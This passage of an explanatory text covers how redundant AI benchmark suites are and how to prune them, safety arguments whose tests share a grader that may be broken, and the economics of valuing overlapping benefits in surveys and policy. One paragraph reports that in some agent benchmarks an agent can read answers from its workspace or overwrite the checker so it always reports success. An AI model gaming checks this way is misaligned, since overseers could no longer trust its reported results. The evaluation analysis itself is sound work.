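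The bottom row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to shorten a suite. The estimated correlations implied that the five benchmarks chosen by explained variance would reach an R² of 0.756, but their predictions were worse than guessing the average. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks, so most of the apparent overlap was estimation error.

Random choice already works well when data are plentiful, and selection helps most when the budget is very small. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. With a budget of 1% of all questions, choosing by gain per question gave an R² of 0.836, compared with 0.707 for random choice and 0.373 for facility location that ignored the number of questions in each subject.

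Selecting by entropy favors the outlier, which is a mistake only if the aim is to predict scores. A safety evaluator may want the outlier because no other test can replace it. The evaluator can weight each benchmark in the facility location formula by how much its hazard matters, and the formula stays submodular. If jailbreaks get five times the weight of either chemistry test, the jailbreak test alone scores 5.5 and college chemistry 3.4, so an evaluator with time for one test would run the jailbreak test. Smola suggests the simpler approach of putting mandatory benchmarks into the set before selection begins.

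### How redundant are current suites?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from the developers' own publications. Only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. For each benchmark, they looked for the most strongly correlated other benchmark among those with at least five models in common. The median correlation across these pairs was 0.97.

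That figure probably overstates the redundancy. If two unrelated benchmarks have normally distributed scores for the same five models, their correlation will reach 0.97, positive or negative, about once in 160 cases. A benchmark compared with a hundred others like this would therefore have a nearly even chance of having a "neighbour" by luck. Many pairs share more than five models, but the paper warns about a correlation of 0.99 between a test of professional work and a test of web search that rests on five models, all of them among the strongest.

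Zeng and Papailiopoulos have better evidence. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 11 points for guessing each benchmark's average. For 27 models released after those used to make the predictions, five known scores were enough for a median error of 4.8 points.

This seems to contradict the bottom row of Smola's table, which comes from a smaller version of the same collection. But Smola's predictions used at most five scores, and R² squares the errors, so a few large ones can lower it sharply. The size of the worst errors doesn't affect a median. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may care mainly about the typical error, but someone checking whether a system is below a safety limit should worry more about the large ones.

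Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided missing scores by running all the tests themselves. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks for agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. Each model ran with two harnesses, the software that connects it to its tools, for a total of 16 configurations. They selected benchmarks one at a time by how strongly the resulting rankings correlated. After 12 choices, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12.

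A correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranks, so the other 42 benchmarks are far from redundant. The 16 configurations also include only eight models from three companies. Still, the 12 benchmarks ranged from very hard to easy, and one of the easy ones was StrongReject, a jailbreak test that a suite built only from the hardest tests might well have left out.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) separates overlap due to general ability from more specific overlap. It covers 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and other skills that robots need, including 159 missing evaluations that Navasardyan and Davtyan ran themselves. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, and it fell to 0.250 after they removed the part that nine general language and vision benchmarks could explain.

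Three pairs of tests kept most of their correlation after the adjustment. One pair tests whether a model can point to the right place in an image, and another tests basic perception, such as judging depth and position. These two pairs had the highest raw correlations, 0.86 and 0.88, and about 0.8 remained, so the tests in each pair probably measure the same skills. The third pair consists of a test of reasoning and planning for robots and a test of understanding a scene from several views. Its correlation fell only from 0.66 to 0.61. Most other pairs that had looked similar did so mainly because strong models do well on everything.

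When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged the two pointing tests into one score and the two perception tests into another, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the average ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine. The merger reduced pointing from two of twelve scores to one of ten. The two pointing tests also had the widest spread of scores, so, as with composite indices, they affected the ranking more than the other tests did, despite having equal weight.

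They don't claim that the merged ranking is the correct one. They also warn that a benchmark may look unique either because it measures something different or because its scores are noisy, and that one published score per model isn't enough to tell which. Repeating the test with new prompts and random seeds would help distinguish the two.

### Safety tests that share a label

Tests with the same safety label often rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. After excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they compared how the rest ranked the models.

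Scores on benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, were consistently correlated. They correlated about as well with scores on benchmarks for other capabilities, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests may not measure separate things. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks of the same type were often close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gives each AI system a single underlying ability for both benchmarks with a model that gives it a separate ability for each. Separate abilities improved predictions nearly three times as much for two safety benchmarks that shared a label as for two capability benchmarks that shared a label, although both improvements were small.

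The way a test is scored explains some of the disagreement. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The effect of a shared concept disappeared when the analysis distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all other tests. Two tests graded by language models may therefore agree partly because the graders score answers in similar ways.

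Some tests may measure something other than what their names suggest. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model, so bias itself is poorly tested.

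Tests of refusal and over-refusal ranked models in nearly opposite orders, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Buyers who look at different tests would therefore choose different models, and both results may be correct. Shi and colleagues ignored the sign of a correlation when they selected benchmarks, so their method would treat two such tests as redundant. That makes sense for prediction, because a high score on one implies a low score on the other, but it is a poor reason to stop checking whether a model refuses harmless requests.

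The safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because bias and refusal each cover several distinct qualities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. That would be a reason to keep more of the tests, but keeping them all adds little if the weak agreement comes from noise or the scoring format. Identifying the cause requires reading the questions, because the correlations alone don't show it. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

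### Hazards that no test examines

A hazard without a test has no column in the score matrix, so analyzing correlations cannot reveal that it is missing. Smola left out whole groups of benchmarks, such as one type of text-embedding task, before choosing which ones to run. The chosen benchmarks then predicted the missing group no better than a random selection did.

A suite can have many tasks and still have such gaps. StrongReject combines 313 forbidden requests with 39 jailbreak methods to make 12,207 tasks, but none of them tests any other jailbreak method. Navasardyan and Davtyan point to a similar gap in robotics. They cite a survey of more than 45 spatial-reasoning benchmarks, most of which focus on static relations between objects. None of the 12 benchmarks they audited measures whether a physical robot completes its task.

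To find gaps, an evaluator has to list the hazards and mark which tests examine each one. The evaluator then needs to add a test for any hazard that has none, and may be able to drop four of five tests that examine the same hazard. The list will be incomplete, but other people can read it and suggest additions.

### Averaging, pruning and comparing suites

A plain average weights each hazard by how many tests happen to cover it. Suppose a suite has four refusal tests and one test of hidden instructions, and each model gets the same score on all four refusal tests. In the table of invented models, the new model averages 82 and the fourth model 81. If the evaluator averages the refusal tests first and then weights the two hazards equally, the fourth model scores higher, 75 to 62.5.

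Grouping the tests by correlation would not have worked here. All five correlate perfectly among the older models, so the evaluator would have merged them into a single score. As with overlapping criteria, whether to merge tests should depend on what they examine.

Pruning is safest when a wrong prediction would do little harm. During development, a team may only want to know which of two versions is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions ranked two models correctly 92% of the time when the models were at least five points apart on a benchmark. Their method can also estimate how reliable each prediction is, and the fifth of predictions rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. Before deciding whether to release a system, an evaluator should run every test whose result could change the decision, however predictable the score looks.

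Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a benchmark can still be worth running when its score is predictable. Running it can show where a model fails, whether the model has seen the questions before and how it handles new kinds of data. Their best set of five covers science, general knowledge, programming and abstract reasoning, but includes no safety test. A safety suite had the weakest best neighbour in the whole collection, a programming test at 0.62.

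Smola warns that developers may tune their systems to a small selected set of tests instead of improving them more broadly, and recommends mandatory benchmarks and periodic runs of the full suite. Full runs also let evaluators check whether the tests they left out still correlate with the others, which they can't do without new scores from the omitted tests.

The number of tests in a suite is a poor guide to how many hazards it covers. A suite of 12 tests may cover more than one of 54, and two developers' averages are not comparable if each chose its own tests. It is better to compare the systems on the tests that both developers ran, then check which hazards each suite omits and how many of its results depend on the same grader.

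### A second line of evidence

To show that a system is safe, engineers sometimes use multi-legged arguments, which support one claim with two or more lines of evidence. One leg might be statistical testing and another a mathematical verification of the program. Bloomfield and Littlewood analysed such arguments in 2003, drawing on research into software with several versions. A second leg should help for the same reason a second version does, but it shares the weakness that one mistaken assumption can undermine both.

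Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system always passes a certain test, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. The grader has a 5% chance of being broken and passing everything, which accounts for half of the unsafe system's passes. After one pass, the evaluator's doubt, meaning the probability that the system is unsafe, falls from 50% to 0.10/1.10 = 9.1%. The table shows how much further it falls with more tests of the same quality.

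| Evidence | Chance that an unsafe system passes everything | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 9.1% |
| Two tests with nothing in common | 1% | 1.0% |
| Two tests with the same grader | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Ten tests with the same grader | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Two tests with the same grader, after a check that cuts its chance of being broken to 1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Eight more tests with the same grader reduce the doubt by about 0.2 percentage points. Checking the grader reduces it by almost four.

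Agent benchmarks share assumptions like this. Shi and colleagues found that some benchmarks let an agent look up the answers in a public dataset or read them from files in its own workspace. In others, the agent shares an environment with the program that checks its work and can overwrite that program to always report success. If a whole suite runs in such an environment, a hundred good results may all depend on the agent never having tried to overwrite the checker.

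Adding a second leg of evidence to an argument can reduce confidence even when the new result is favourable. Littlewood and Wright showed this in 2007 with a model of an argument that combined testing and verification. In one plausible case, the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what the first leg had left, but in others a fully supportive second leg left more doubt than the first leg alone.

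If the grader might be broken, passing a second test can increase the evaluator's doubt that a system is safe. Suppose the second test is so hard that, with a working grader, only 30% of safe systems and 3% of unsafe ones pass. If the grader were known to work, a pass would be strong evidence of safety, since safe systems are ten times as likely to pass. But a broken grader passes everything, so a pass on such a hard test also makes it more likely that the grader is broken, which casts doubt on the first result too. Given a 5% chance that the grader is broken, a safe system has a 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 33.5% chance of passing both tests, and an unsafe one has a chance of about 5.15%. The evaluator's probability that the system is unsafe rises from 9.1% after the first pass to 13.3% after the second.

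Littlewood and Wright did not say how often this happens with real systems. An evaluator can reduce the risk by giving the grader some answers known to be harmful before trusting a surprisingly good result.

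## What economic theory says nested reductions are worth

To decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, a government usually has to express the benefit in money. Economists measure a benefit by willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay for it. That amount depends on what else the person has, so two benefits can overlap in value even when they have nothing physical in common.

Suppose a town has two dirty lakes, A and B. A household would pay $60 to clean either one and $80 to clean both, because it has little use for a second place to swim. Each cleanup costs $45 per household.

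| Decision | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean one lake | $60 | $45 | $15 |
| Clean both | $80 | $90 | −$10 |
| Clean both, adding the separate values | $120 | $90 | $30 |

The town should clean one lake, and it doesn't matter which. But if a different agency evaluates each lake, both projects pass and the town ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Too many proposals pass

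In *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, Hoehn and Randall (1985) argue that governments generally assess regulation wrongly by valuing the parts of a policy separately and adding the results. Since 1981, an executive order had required American agencies to show that the benefits of major regulations outweighed the costs. Analysts typically had separate teams value each part of a complex policy as if it were the only change. In their air-quality case, adding these values overstated the total benefit by about 35%. The argument is best known from their 1989 article, *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*.

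Their proof compares the sum of the programmes' separate net benefits, which can grow without limit, with their true combined net benefit, which cannot exceed what the household has. Suppose a household has $50,000, and there is always another programme that, judged alone, seems to be worth at least $100 more to the household than it costs. After 500 programmes, the separate net benefits add up to at least $50,000, so with any more programmes the sum must be too high. If each programme also costs at least some minimum amount, the total cost keeps rising while the household's true WTP for the whole set stays within its means. Eventually the set costs more than it is worth, even though each programme still passes a cost-benefit test when judged alone.

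The number of programmes needed to make the set harmful depends on their costs and how closely they substitute for one another, and in the two-lake case two are enough.

### The adding-up condition

Hoehn and Randall describe two correct methods. An analyst can value the whole package in one step, or value the parts in sequence, assuming each time that the household already has the earlier parts and has paid for them.

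To see why the two methods agree, write e for the least money the household would need to be as well off as it is now. With both lakes dirty, this is its present income, say $50,000. With Lake A clean it could manage on $49,940, and with both clean on $49,920. WTP is the difference between two such amounts:

V(A) = e(neither) − e(A) = 50,000 − 49,940 = 60

V(B given A) = e(A) − e(A and B) = 49,940 − 49,920 = 20

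When these are added, e(A) cancels:

V(A) + V(B given A) = e(neither) − e(A and B) = V(A and B) = 80

Economists call this the adding-up condition. As with sequential fractions in epidemiology, the order of valuation changes the value of each part but not the total. Lake B's separate value is $60 because it is measured from e(neither), which is the wrong starting point once Lake A is clean.

Rational people can therefore give separate values that add up to more than their value for the package. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, uses this to defend surveys that ask people for their WTP. He argues that a proper adding-up test must tell people that the first good has already been provided and what it cost them before asking about the second. For two goods, this takes three groups of respondents. One values the first good, one values the second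 given the first, and one values both.

Failing that test is harder to excuse. Suppose people would pay $60 for Lake A, another $50 for Lake B once A is clean, and $80 for both together. The same two clean lakes are then worth $110 or $80, depending on whether people value them one after the other or together. Substitution can't explain the gap, because the $50 should already account for it.

Answers may still fail to add up for understandable reasons. Respondents may not believe that Lake A is already clean, and so give an answer closer to their separate value for B. They may also get a "warm glow", or satisfaction, from contributing. If each payment brings $10 worth of it, a household might pay $70 for the first lake and $30 for the second, but only $90 for both in a single payment. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, argues that warm glow is a real benefit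 that valuation studies should count. But households don't receive more of it when an analyst divides one tax-funded programme into two on paper.

Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, object that the adding-up test requires more assumptions about preferences than a scope test, which only checks that people value a larger good more than a smaller one inside it. The adding-up test also requires exact amounts, and the cancellation works only if the household pays its full $60 for Lake A. If it pays the actual cost of $45, it is $15 better off and might offer slightly more for Lake B, but the difference should be negligible with sums this small.

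### What theory allows for a part and a whole

Researchers use the term "embedding effect" for two different patterns. In one, people value a good less as part of a package than on its own. Theory predicts this for substitutes, as when Lake B's value falls from $60 to $20. In the other, people value a package no more than one of its parts, which conflicts with theory if they want what the rest of the package adds.

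Equal values for a package and one of its parts are correct if people gain nothing from the rest of the package. In the four-measure example, C prevents nothing that A does not already prevent, so a well-informed person would pay as much for A alone as for A and C together, and nothing for C once A is in place. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson 1997) makes the same point about nested goods in general. Theory requires the whole to be worth at least as much as the part, but it requires a strictly higher value only if people still benefit from the remainder. A researcher who finds equal values should therefore first check whether the larger package offers more.

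### Losses work the other way round

Carson, Flores and Hanemann (1993), in *On the Creation and Destruction of Public Goods*, show that the order in which people value goods has opposite effects on gains and losses. If the goods are substitutes, people will pay the most for a new one when they value it first and the least when they value it last. The compensation they would accept for losing one is lowest when they lose it first and highest when they lose it last.

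Suppose both lakes are clean and a factory threatens to pollute them. With the same dollar values, a household loses $20 if Lake A is polluted while Lake B stays clean, and another $60 if Lake B is then polluted too. An analyst who valued each loss separately would count $20 + $20 = $40, half the true loss of $80. Adding last-in credits makes the same error. Adding separate values therefore overstates the gains from improvements and understates the losses from damage, and Hoehn and Randall note that both errors make a policy look better than it is.

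Courts and agencies often use WTP to approximate the compensation owed for damage, because questions about compensation are hard to ask. Carson and colleagues recommend valuing the damaged good first in a WTP sequence, which they say gives the closest estimate but is still too low. Their proof assumes that the other goods are at the same level when WTP and compensation are compared. If they aren't, WTP can exceed the compensation owed. A household would pay $60 for a clean Lake A if Lake B is dirty, but if both lakes are clean, it would need only about $20 in compensation for losing A.

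*Sequencing and Valuing Public Goods* (Carson, Flores and Hanemann, 1998) also sets out the conditions under which a good's value doesn't depend on what else is provided, and strict substitutes never meet those conditions.

The wording of a question can decide which of these cases applies. Diamond (1993), in *Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys*, considers a person who gets utility U(b), measured in dollars, from the existence of b birds. There are x birds now. A survey can ask about saving y birds in two ways:

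z birds are in danger, and a programme would save y of them: WTP = U(x − z + y) − U(x − z)

only y birds are in danger, and a programme would save them all: WTP = U(x) − U(x − y)

If each additional bird is worth less than the one before, WTP rises less than proportionally with y in the first case and more than proportionally in the second. With the second wording, saving 200,000 birds should be worth at least 100 times as much as saving 2,000.

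Carson replies that such predictions about size depend on strong assumptions that are unlikely to hold for the goods in these surveys. Someone who is upset by any avoidable killing, and only slightly more by a larger one, would break Diamond's rule without being confused. But Diamond is right that the wording matters, because a researcher who doesn't say what happens to the other birds can't tell whether the parts should add up to more or less than the whole.

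### How much income can explain

Paying for one programme leaves less money for the next. Hoehn and Randall prove that this alone makes two goods compete, even if enjoying one has no connection with enjoying the other. Goods that people use together, such as a clean lake and a road to it, are complements only if that connection outweighs the competition for money.

The income effect is small when the payments are small. In a simple model, a household values each improvement at the same percentage of its remaining income. At 10%, a household with $50,000 would pay $5,000 for one improvement and $4,500 for a second like it. If it would pay only $60 for the first, it would pay $59.93 for the second. Income therefore explains about 7 cents of the $40 fall in the value of Lake B, and substitution has to explain the rest.

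Whitehead suggests that people may have a separate budget for environmental goods, so a payment takes a larger share of that budget than of their income. With a budget of $500, the same model gives $52.80 for the second improvement, still far above $20. In standard theory, a household would also move money into that budget from elsewhere if the lake were worth it.

### Small risks of death

For most safety measures, the main benefit is a small reduction in many people's risk of dying. Economists measure this benefit in money using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, or $1,000 divided by 1/10,000. US agencies have used somewhat higher figures in recent years. The figure describes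 how people trade money for small changes in risk, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

In the standard model, a person with wealth w has a probability p of dying, utility u(w) if they live, and utility v(w), from leaving money to others, if they die. The rate at which they would trade money for a lower risk is:

Value of a statistical life = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + pv′(w)]

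The numerator is how much better off the person is alive than dead, and the denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar. Reducing a risk by 1 in 10,000, and paying for it, hardly changes either. The next reduction of the same size should therefore be worth almost as much as the first. The risk analysts James Hammitt and John Graham argued in 1999 that willingness to pay for small risk reductions should be nearly proportional to their size.

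The table shows an example for a person with $1 million, whose utility from wealth w is w to the power 0.1 if alive and zero if dead.

| Present risk of dying | Each reduction | WTP for the first | WTP for the second | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $999 | 0.1% |
| 5 in 100 | 1 in 100 | $99,400 | $88,700 | 11% |

For the small risk, theory allows the value to fall by about a dollar. A household may consistently value a second clean lake at a third of the first, but, at least in this model, a person cannot consistently value a second, equal reduction in a small risk of death at a third of the first. Substitution is therefore a good defence of such results in many surveys about lakes, but a poor defence of them in surveys about small mortality risks.

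The defence is stronger if people care about more than the probability of dying. They may dread cancer more than a car crash, or value a programme for what it does for other people. They may also suspect that two programmes would save the same lives, in which case the second reduces their risk by less.

### Count the joint reduction, then value it once

The value of a small risk reduction is nearly proportional to its size, so almost all the overlap between two life-saving measures comes from the deaths that both would prevent. The analyst should therefore estimate the joint risk reduction first, then put a money value on it once.

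Suppose each of the 100 incidents in the four-measure example would kill one person in a population of a million, and everyone faces the same risk. At $10 million per statistical life, each person would pay $10 for every death prevented.

| Measures | Deaths prevented | WTP per person |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | $400 |
| B alone | 30 | $300 |
| A and B | 50 | $500 |
| B given A | 10 | $100 |

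The values meet the adding-up condition, since $400 + $100 = $500. Adding the separate values gives $700, which counts 20 deaths twice. If B costs $150 per person, it passes a benefit-cost test on its own but fails once A is in place.

An analyst should correct for the overlap only once. If survey respondents were told that A is in place before they stated what they would pay for B, their answers already account for the overlap. Subtracting the 20 shared deaths again would make B look worthless or even harmful.

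### Benefits that contain other benefits

Double counting can also occur within a single measure, when one category of benefit includes another. Suppose an asthma attack costs $1,000 to treat, of which the patient pays $200 and her insurer pays $800. She also loses $100 in wages. She would pay up to $500 to avoid the attack, made up of $300 for the money she would lose and $200 for the discomfort. The total benefit of preventing the attack is her $500 plus the insurer's $800, or $1,300. An analyst who adds the whole treatment bill and the lost wages to her $500 gets $1,600, which counts her $300 twice.

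The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, addresses double counting. President Trump ordered that edition back into use in January 2025. It values preventing a nonfatal illness or injury at what the people at risk would pay to avoid it, plus the net costs to others, such as public spending on medical care. The first amount already reflects medical bills that patients would pay themselves, so analysts should add only the bills that others would pay. Similarly, what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death already reflects the income they would lose by dying, so an analyst who uses the value of a statistical life should not add lost earnings.

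House prices can also reflect the value of safety. Suppose families near a chemical plant would each pay $500 a year to eliminate the risk of an explosion. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent benefit of $500 a year is worth $10,000 today. If buyers know about the risk, homes near the plant might sell for about $10,000 less than similar homes elsewhere. Removing the risk would raise their prices by that amount, but the increase is the same benefit in another form, so counting both would give $20,000 per home instead of $10,000.

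House prices may still leave out part of the benefit. They don't include the safety of the plant's workers or people passing through, and they reflect only hazards that buyers know about. An analyst can avoid double counting by using house prices for the residents and the value of a statistical life only for everyone else.

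## Experiments on how people value a part and the whole

A cleaner river or a safer road has no market price, so economists often use contingent valuation, a survey method that describes the change and asks people what they would pay for it. If the answers are real valuations, people should value a package at least as much as any of its parts, and the values of parts valued in sequence should add up to the value of the package. Many surveys have failed one or both tests, and researchers have argued for decades about whether the surveys, the theory or the respondents are at fault.

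### Rescue equipment in Vancouver

*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) reports the experiment that started most of the argument. It surveyed three groups of greater Vancouver residents by telephone. Group 1 valued a package of environmental services covering wilderness, wildlife, parks, disaster preparedness, air pollution control, water quality and industrial waste disposal. They then said how much of that amount should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share should go to rescue equipment and personnel. Group 2 started with disaster preparedness, and Group 3 valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. Bishop reproduces the average answers.

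| What people valued | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, points out that these data contain two embedding effects. One is a failed scope test. People offered $136, $152 or $123 for whichever good they heard about first, and the medians did not differ significantly. They would apparently pay as much for rescue equipment as for a package that also included clean air, clean water and parks. Substitution could explain this only if people who already had the rescue equipment would pay nothing for the rest of the package.

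The other effect is dependence on order. Rescue equipment was worth $123 when people valued it alone and $14 when they reached it last. Both substitution and the procedure can lower a value like this. Group 1 divided an amount they had already given instead of stating a new value for rescue equipment. If they had spread $136 evenly over the seven services, each would have received about $19. Much of the fall in value therefore follows from the failed scope test, because people offered no more for seven services than for one, so each service's share had to be small.

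Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that such values are arbitrary. Their conclusion soon mattered in court because the Exxon Valdez tanker had spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. According to Whitehead's *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Alaska hired economists to estimate the damage, and Exxon hired others to refute them. In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the US agency NOAA called embedding potentially very damaging to contingent valuation. The panel did not reject the method, but it asked researchers to test whether respondents' answers varied with the scope of what they were valuing.

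### Are people buying moral satisfaction?

Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people answer as if they were donating to a good cause. A donor gets moral satisfaction from helping, and may get nearly as much from a small programme as from a large one. If so, *contingent valuation* surveys that ask for donations should be especially likely to produce answers that barely change with the size of the programme. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* gives some support for this. It found that a model of altruism could explain what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax.

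Bishop replies that the explanation mixes up two ideas. In the economist James Andreoni's theory, warm glow comes from actually giving money. Critics of contingent valuation often seem to mean what Bishop calls the good feelings hypothesis, that people name generous amounts in a survey because it feels good and costs them nothing. He argues that real warm glow would produce equal values for a part and a whole only among people who care about giving and not at all about what their money achieves. Equal values would accurately reflect what those people would pay, but would be useless to a government deciding how much rescue equipment to buy.

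Bishop challenges the good feelings hypothesis by asking why Group 1 stopped getting free satisfaction when they came to disaster preparedness. This objection is weak because they could only divide the amount they had already named. His better evidence comes from experiments that don't involve good causes.

*Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?* (Bateman, Munro and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which people made offers for real restaurant vouchers for a main course, a dessert or both. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the voucher at that price. This meant nobody could gain by offering more or less than the voucher was worth to them. The values of the parts consistently added up to more than the value of the whole. A diner may want dessert less after a main course, which could explain some of the gap if people valued each voucher separately.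 But Bateman and colleagues say the traditional explanations would not have predicted the result, and they suspect that people's preferences have properties that standard theory leaves out.

In 2008, Clark and Friesen sold bundles of orange juice, pens and a disposable camera in the same way. Bishop reports that people again valued an item differently alone than as part of a larger bundle. The effect disappeared when the bundles went to charity instead. This is the opposite of what we would expect if moral satisfaction caused the effect, but one experiment with consumer goods is weak evidence about how people value clean air.

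Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran eleven experiments to compare explanations for this insensitivity. Their results favoured what they call prominence, in which people pay attention to the type of good, such as wildlife or safety, and much less to how much of it they would get. The results were generally inconsistent with three other explanations: that people think of the payment as a contribution, that they get a warm glow from taking part, and that they have a fixed budget for certain kinds of goods. The last is close to Whitehead's suggestion of a separate environmental budget. One experiment also suggested that people think only of the good they are asked about and not of others like it.

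Prominence explains the Vancouver answers fairly well without assuming that people are generous or dishonest. It also suggests a remedy, which is to make the quantity easier to notice. Baron and Greene thought some methods from decision analysis could help with this.

### Surveys that pass a scope test

Some surveys find higher values for larger packages. Hoevenagel (1996), in *The validity of the contingent valuation method*, surveyed six samples of the Dutch population. Respondents valued a package of six goods more highly than one of the goods in it, and the same was true of a package of two. Hoevenagel attributes this to clear descriptions of the goods.

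The order effect did appear in the Dutch data, but only among people who had valued the package before the single good. People who had only received information about the package gave the single good the same value as people who had heard nothing about it. Valuing the package first lowered the value people gave the single good, perhaps because they then divided the package's value, as Group 1 had to do in Vancouver.

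The best-known case of people failing to value the whole more than the part comes from a 1994 study of migratory birds by Boyle, Desvousges and colleagues. Separate groups said what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average answers were nearly the same. Even if respondents object to any needless killing, their answers don't help decide whether to pay for protecting 200,000 birds rather than 2,000.

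People can also value a larger quantity less than a smaller one. Bishop describes a survey in northern Wisconsin, which had about 200 wolves. Residents would pay more to raise the number to 300 than to 800, because many feared for their pets, their livestock and the deer. This survey would fail a scope test even though its respondents understood the question.

Counting passes and failures does not settle much either. Whitehead reports that a 2012 review by Desvousges, Mathews and Train classed only a little over a third of studies as clear passes and the rest as failures or mixed. Two of his own papers show that a study's class can depend on which results are published. One was classed as mixed because it reported how the result changed under different statistical assumptions. The other originally did the same, but a referee called the extra checks nonsense and the journal printed only a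 version that passed.

Passing a scope test also proves little by itself, since it requires only that WTP be detectably higher for the larger good. Whitehead prefers to report a scope elasticity, the percentage by which WTP rises when the good grows by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the good raises WTP by about 15%. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020) object in *Reply to Whitehead* that this only changes the question from whether the response is large enough to whether the elasticity is large enough. They are right that the elasticity needs a standard for comparison, and theory doesn't supply one for most environmental goods.

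### A river, a lake and four parts

The adding-up test provides a standard. Desvousges, Mathews and Train published one in 2015, using a survey that Chapman and colleagues had written for an Oklahoma lawsuit over poultry litter that had polluted the Illinois River and Tenkiller Lake. Under the whole programme, the state would treat the water with alum, restoring the river in 10 years instead of 50 and the lake in 20 instead of 60.

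The test divided this programme into four parts and gave each to a different group. For the second part, people read that the river would recover in 10 years anyway, and that alum could restore the lake in 50 years instead of 60. The other three parts covered the river's faster recovery and the remaining 30-year reduction in the lake's recovery time. Each person saw one programme at one price, between $10 and $405, and said whether they would pay it.

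Desvousges, Mathews and Train used a deliberately low estimate, which treats a household that would pay $45 but not $80 as willing to pay exactly $45. By this method, the whole programme was worth $201 and its four parts added up to $610, about three times as much. If people had cared about clean water but not about how much they got or how soon, they would have valued each part as highly as the whole, and the parts would have added up to four times the value of the whole.

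Respondents valued two of the parts significantly less than the whole, so the survey would have passed an ordinary scope test on those parts, but it clearly failed the adding-up test. The researchers concluded that either the survey had not drawn out truthful answers or people's preferences did not fit standard theory.

Whitehead objects that respondents were never told they had already paid for the earlier parts. He therefore treats the four values as stand-alone values, which may properly add up to more than the value of the whole when the parts are substitutes. Desvousges, Mathews and Train answer that each group was told which improvements were already coming. The survey text, which Whitehead reproduces, supports them because it presents the river's recovery as a fact before the question about the lake. Respondents' values for the lake should therefore already reflect any substitution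 between the two.

The missing payments matter less. In the income model applied to the two lakes, a household with $50,000 that had already paid the full $610 would value further improvements 1.2% less. That would lower the total by less than $8, compared with a gap of $409. Desvousges, Mathews and Train also tested for income effects and found them too small to change the result.

Whitehead proposes instead counting the survey as a failure only if the parts add up to less than the whole. That would make the test useless for its purpose, as noted in the reply, because when people ignore scope, their values for the parts add up to more than their value for the whole.

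### How much can the data bear?

A better objection concerns the quality of the data. Whitehead notes in *A Comment on “Reply to ‘On the adequacy of scope test results’”*, a 2017 working paper revised in 2019, that the share of people who said yes was sometimes larger at a higher price. For the whole programme, 61% of those asked to pay $45 said yes, compared with 69% of those asked to pay $80. The sample came from an inexpensive opt-in online panel, and some respondents may have given the price little attention. But fewer than 30 people saw each price for the whole programme, so a difference of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance.

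Desvousges, Mathews and Train reply that these problems are common. They examined 15 data sets from Whitehead's own papers and found that in 12 of them, the share of respondents saying yes also rose at one or more of the price increases. This is a fair answer to the charge that their survey was unusually bad, but it doesn't make their estimates more precise.

Whitehead also tried other ways of estimating the values. The table gives approximate results from the working paper.

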